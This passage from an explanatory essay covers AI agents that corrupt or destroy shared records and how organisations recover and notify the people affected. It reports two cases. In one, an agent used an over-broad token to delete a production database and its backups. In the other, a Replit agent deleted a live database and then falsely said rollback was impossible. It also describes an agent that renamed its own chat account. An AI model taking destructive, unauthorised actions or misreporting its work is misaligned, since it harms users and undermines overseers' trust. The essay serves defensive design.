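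The agent used a token (a credential for programs) stored on disk. PocketOS had created the token for routine work on web domains and didn't know that it could also delete live volumes, according to a Readwise copy of founder Jer Crane's post. A narrower token would have made the deletion impossible. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's own account by Abdelwahab, reproduces the single request the agent sent. Railway didn't ask for confirmation. It also stored the volume's backups in the volume itself, so the request deleted them too. Crane, posting as lifeof_jer, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the deletion took nine seconds.

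Crane initially wrote that the latest backup he could recover was three months old, and early reports treated the newer data as lost for good. Railway then recovered the data, which SecureWorld reports took about an hour and used separate disaster backups stored elsewhere. The disruption lasted more than 30 hours, according to Particle News' summary *AI agent wipes PocketOS database and backups in 9 seconds*, and during that time rental businesses rebuilt their bookings from payments, calendars and emails. Someone presumably then had to combine those bookings with the recovered database, since replacing one with the other would have erased valid records.

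Before the PocketOS incident, Railway delayed deletions for 48 hours when a customer made them through its website, but deletions requested by programs took effect at once. Earlier that month, another customer had asked for help with a deleted volume in the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, and a Railway employee replied that deletions requested by programs were immediate and permanent. After the incident, Railway applied the 48-hour delay to both routes, according to its account, which is quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*. Daily.dev's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* summarizes the same account and reports that Railway now also delays the deletion of backups.

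Delayed deletion can confuse users who don't know about the delay. *Detached volumes can't be deleted* (meirelon) describes a customer who saw that a volume was still listed after its deletion and kept resending the command. An agent could make the same mistake, so the confirmation should give the date the data will disappear.

Keeping deleted data for two days is enough when the loss stops a business from working, because people notice quickly. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. But if an agent deletes one invoice, the accountant may not notice until the end of the month, and the duplicate in the example went unnoticed for 47 days. A firm should therefore keep deleted entries for longer than its slowest regular check could take to find the mistake, which means more than a year for a ledger that is audited once a year.

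### Replit, July 2025

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database while Jason Lemkin, an investor, was using the agent to build an application. By his account, the agent told him a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every earlier version. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked.

Crane was also wrong about what could be recovered, but he had better grounds than Lemkin, who had only the agent's statement. According to Railway's documentation, deleting a volume deleted its backups, and Crane couldn't see the disaster-recovery copies. After a deletion, the overseer should stop the agent, ask the hosting company what copies exist, and restore one to a separate place. Nobody should start rebuilding the data by hand, or give up on it, just because an agent says it is gone.

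### Tracing what a wrong entry has affected

Correcting the duplicate invoice also means finding everyone and everything that used it. The accountant can use the audit trail to list the entries that cite the invoice, then look for whatever used those entries, and continue until nothing new appears. *Always-On Agents* recommends linking every outside effect to the records that justified it, so that a bad record can be traced to a limited list of effects to repair.

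| What followed from the duplicate | How the accountant can find it | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| A payment of 1,000 dollars | Repair company's account and bank statement | Refund of 500 dollars |
| The tax report | List of reports produced since 3 September | Amended report |
| The agent's note that this company bills twice | Search of the agent's stored notes | Correct the note |
| An email saying that the repair budget is spent | Messages that quote the budget | Send a correction |
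| A manager's decision to postpone another repair | Ask the people who received the email | Reconsider the decision |

The last item leaves no link in the software. If the firm logs who opened the budget, the log can suggest whom to ask, but it can't show who relied on the figure. The list will also include items the error didn't change. Recalculating each report with $500 instead of $1,000 shows which ones need correcting.

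An agent's notes and plans need particular attention because the agent may keep acting on them. Wang, Wen and colleagues studied 95 failed runs by systems in which several agents work together. In 74 of them, the agents kept and reused a faulty belief, plan or other information. In 68, evidence contradicting the error appeared before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven. Agents tried to respond to problems in 34 runs, usually by making a new plan or trying again. None of these responses completely removed the faulty information.

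Restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the error came from something such as the plan or the original instructions, so the agent would have made it again. A language model made these judgements, and the researchers had not measured whether human readers would agree. The systems mostly answered questions and wrote code in isolated environments. In 92 runs they changed nothing that other people use, so the study couldn't measure which effects of an error remain in a shared record after the agent is restored.

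It does describe one such case from another test, set in a simulated software company. An agent needed to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, a question. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then spent the next 81 turns waiting for an answer. Restoring the agent's memory would have removed its false belief that it had asked Alex, but the company's user directory would still have contained the wrong name.

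Restoring an agent can also create new errors. Wang, Wen and colleagues cite a security study in which agents repeated a payment after being returned to an earlier state. If the firm restored its bookkeeping agent to its 2 September state, the agent could treat the repair invoice as new and pay it a third time. Before restarting the agent, the firm should give it a list of the actions that have already taken effect.

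### What cannot be undone, and who has to know

According to Waghmare and Sufi, an action can be undone exactly only if someone saved the complete earlier state, the person or agent responsible can write it back without outside help, and nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the change. In their draft classification of 536 tools for agents, 203 can change something, and 115 of those can do so irreversibly. These labels are uncertain, because only 75 of 148 ratings matched when one of the researchers reviewed a sample with AI help.

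Many errors in shared records fail the third condition. If a nurse has given 50 milligrams instead of 5, correcting the note doesn't remove the drug from the patient's body. If an email reveals someone's salary, its reader still knows the salary after the sender deletes the email. In such cases the organisation can only limit the harm, and to do that it has to tell people quickly.

The people to tell first are those who may still act on the wrong entry. For the wrong dose, these are the nurse, the pharmacist and any other hospital that received the note, followed by the patient and the patient's doctor. For the duplicate invoice, they are the repair company, the tax office if the report needs amending, and the manager who postponed the other repair. The message should give the wrong value, the correct value and when the wrong one was visible, so recipients can work out which of their decisions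 to check.

Article 19 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an organisation that corrects personal data to inform everyone to whom it disclosed the data, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. Article 33 generally gives an organisation 72 hours to notify the regulator of a security breach that leads to the loss or alteration of personal data, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk.

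### Horizon and the right to contest an entry

All of this assumes the organisation accepts that the entry is wrong. In Britain, the Post Office refused to accept this for years. Its Horizon system was conventional accounting software, not AI, and recorded how much money each branch should hold. When a branch had less than the system showed, the Post Office generally held the subpostmaster who ran it responsible. Many subpostmasters paid the supposed shortfalls with their own money, and some went to prison for theft or false accounting.

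In 2019 the High Court found that faults in Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, had caused false shortfalls in branch accounts. Subpostmasters had struggled to prove this because courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless shown evidence otherwise, and the Post Office and Fujitsu, which built the system, held most of that evidence. Fujitsu staff could also change branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office had denied. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 subpostmasters' convictions in 2021, and Parliament overturned hundreds more in 2024.

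Suppose the bookkeeping agent records that an employee owes the firm 500 dollars in missing cash. To contest the entry, the employee needs to see the receipts or cash counts behind it and its full history, including changes by support staff and other agents. The employee also needs to know about similar errors by the same version of the agent, because a single unexplained shortfall looks like carelessness or theft. Fujitsu's log of known faults in Horizon could have helped subpostmasters in this way.

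Someone who did not make the entry and has no stake in it should decide the dispute and have the power to correct the ledger. The firm should have to show that the money is missing, since it chose the agent and holds its records. Until the dispute is settled, the ledger should show the entry as contested, and the firm should not deduct the 500 dollars from the employee's pay. In European law, Article 18 of the GDPR provides part of this protection by letting people who dispute the accuracy of their personal data have its use restricted while the organisation checks it.
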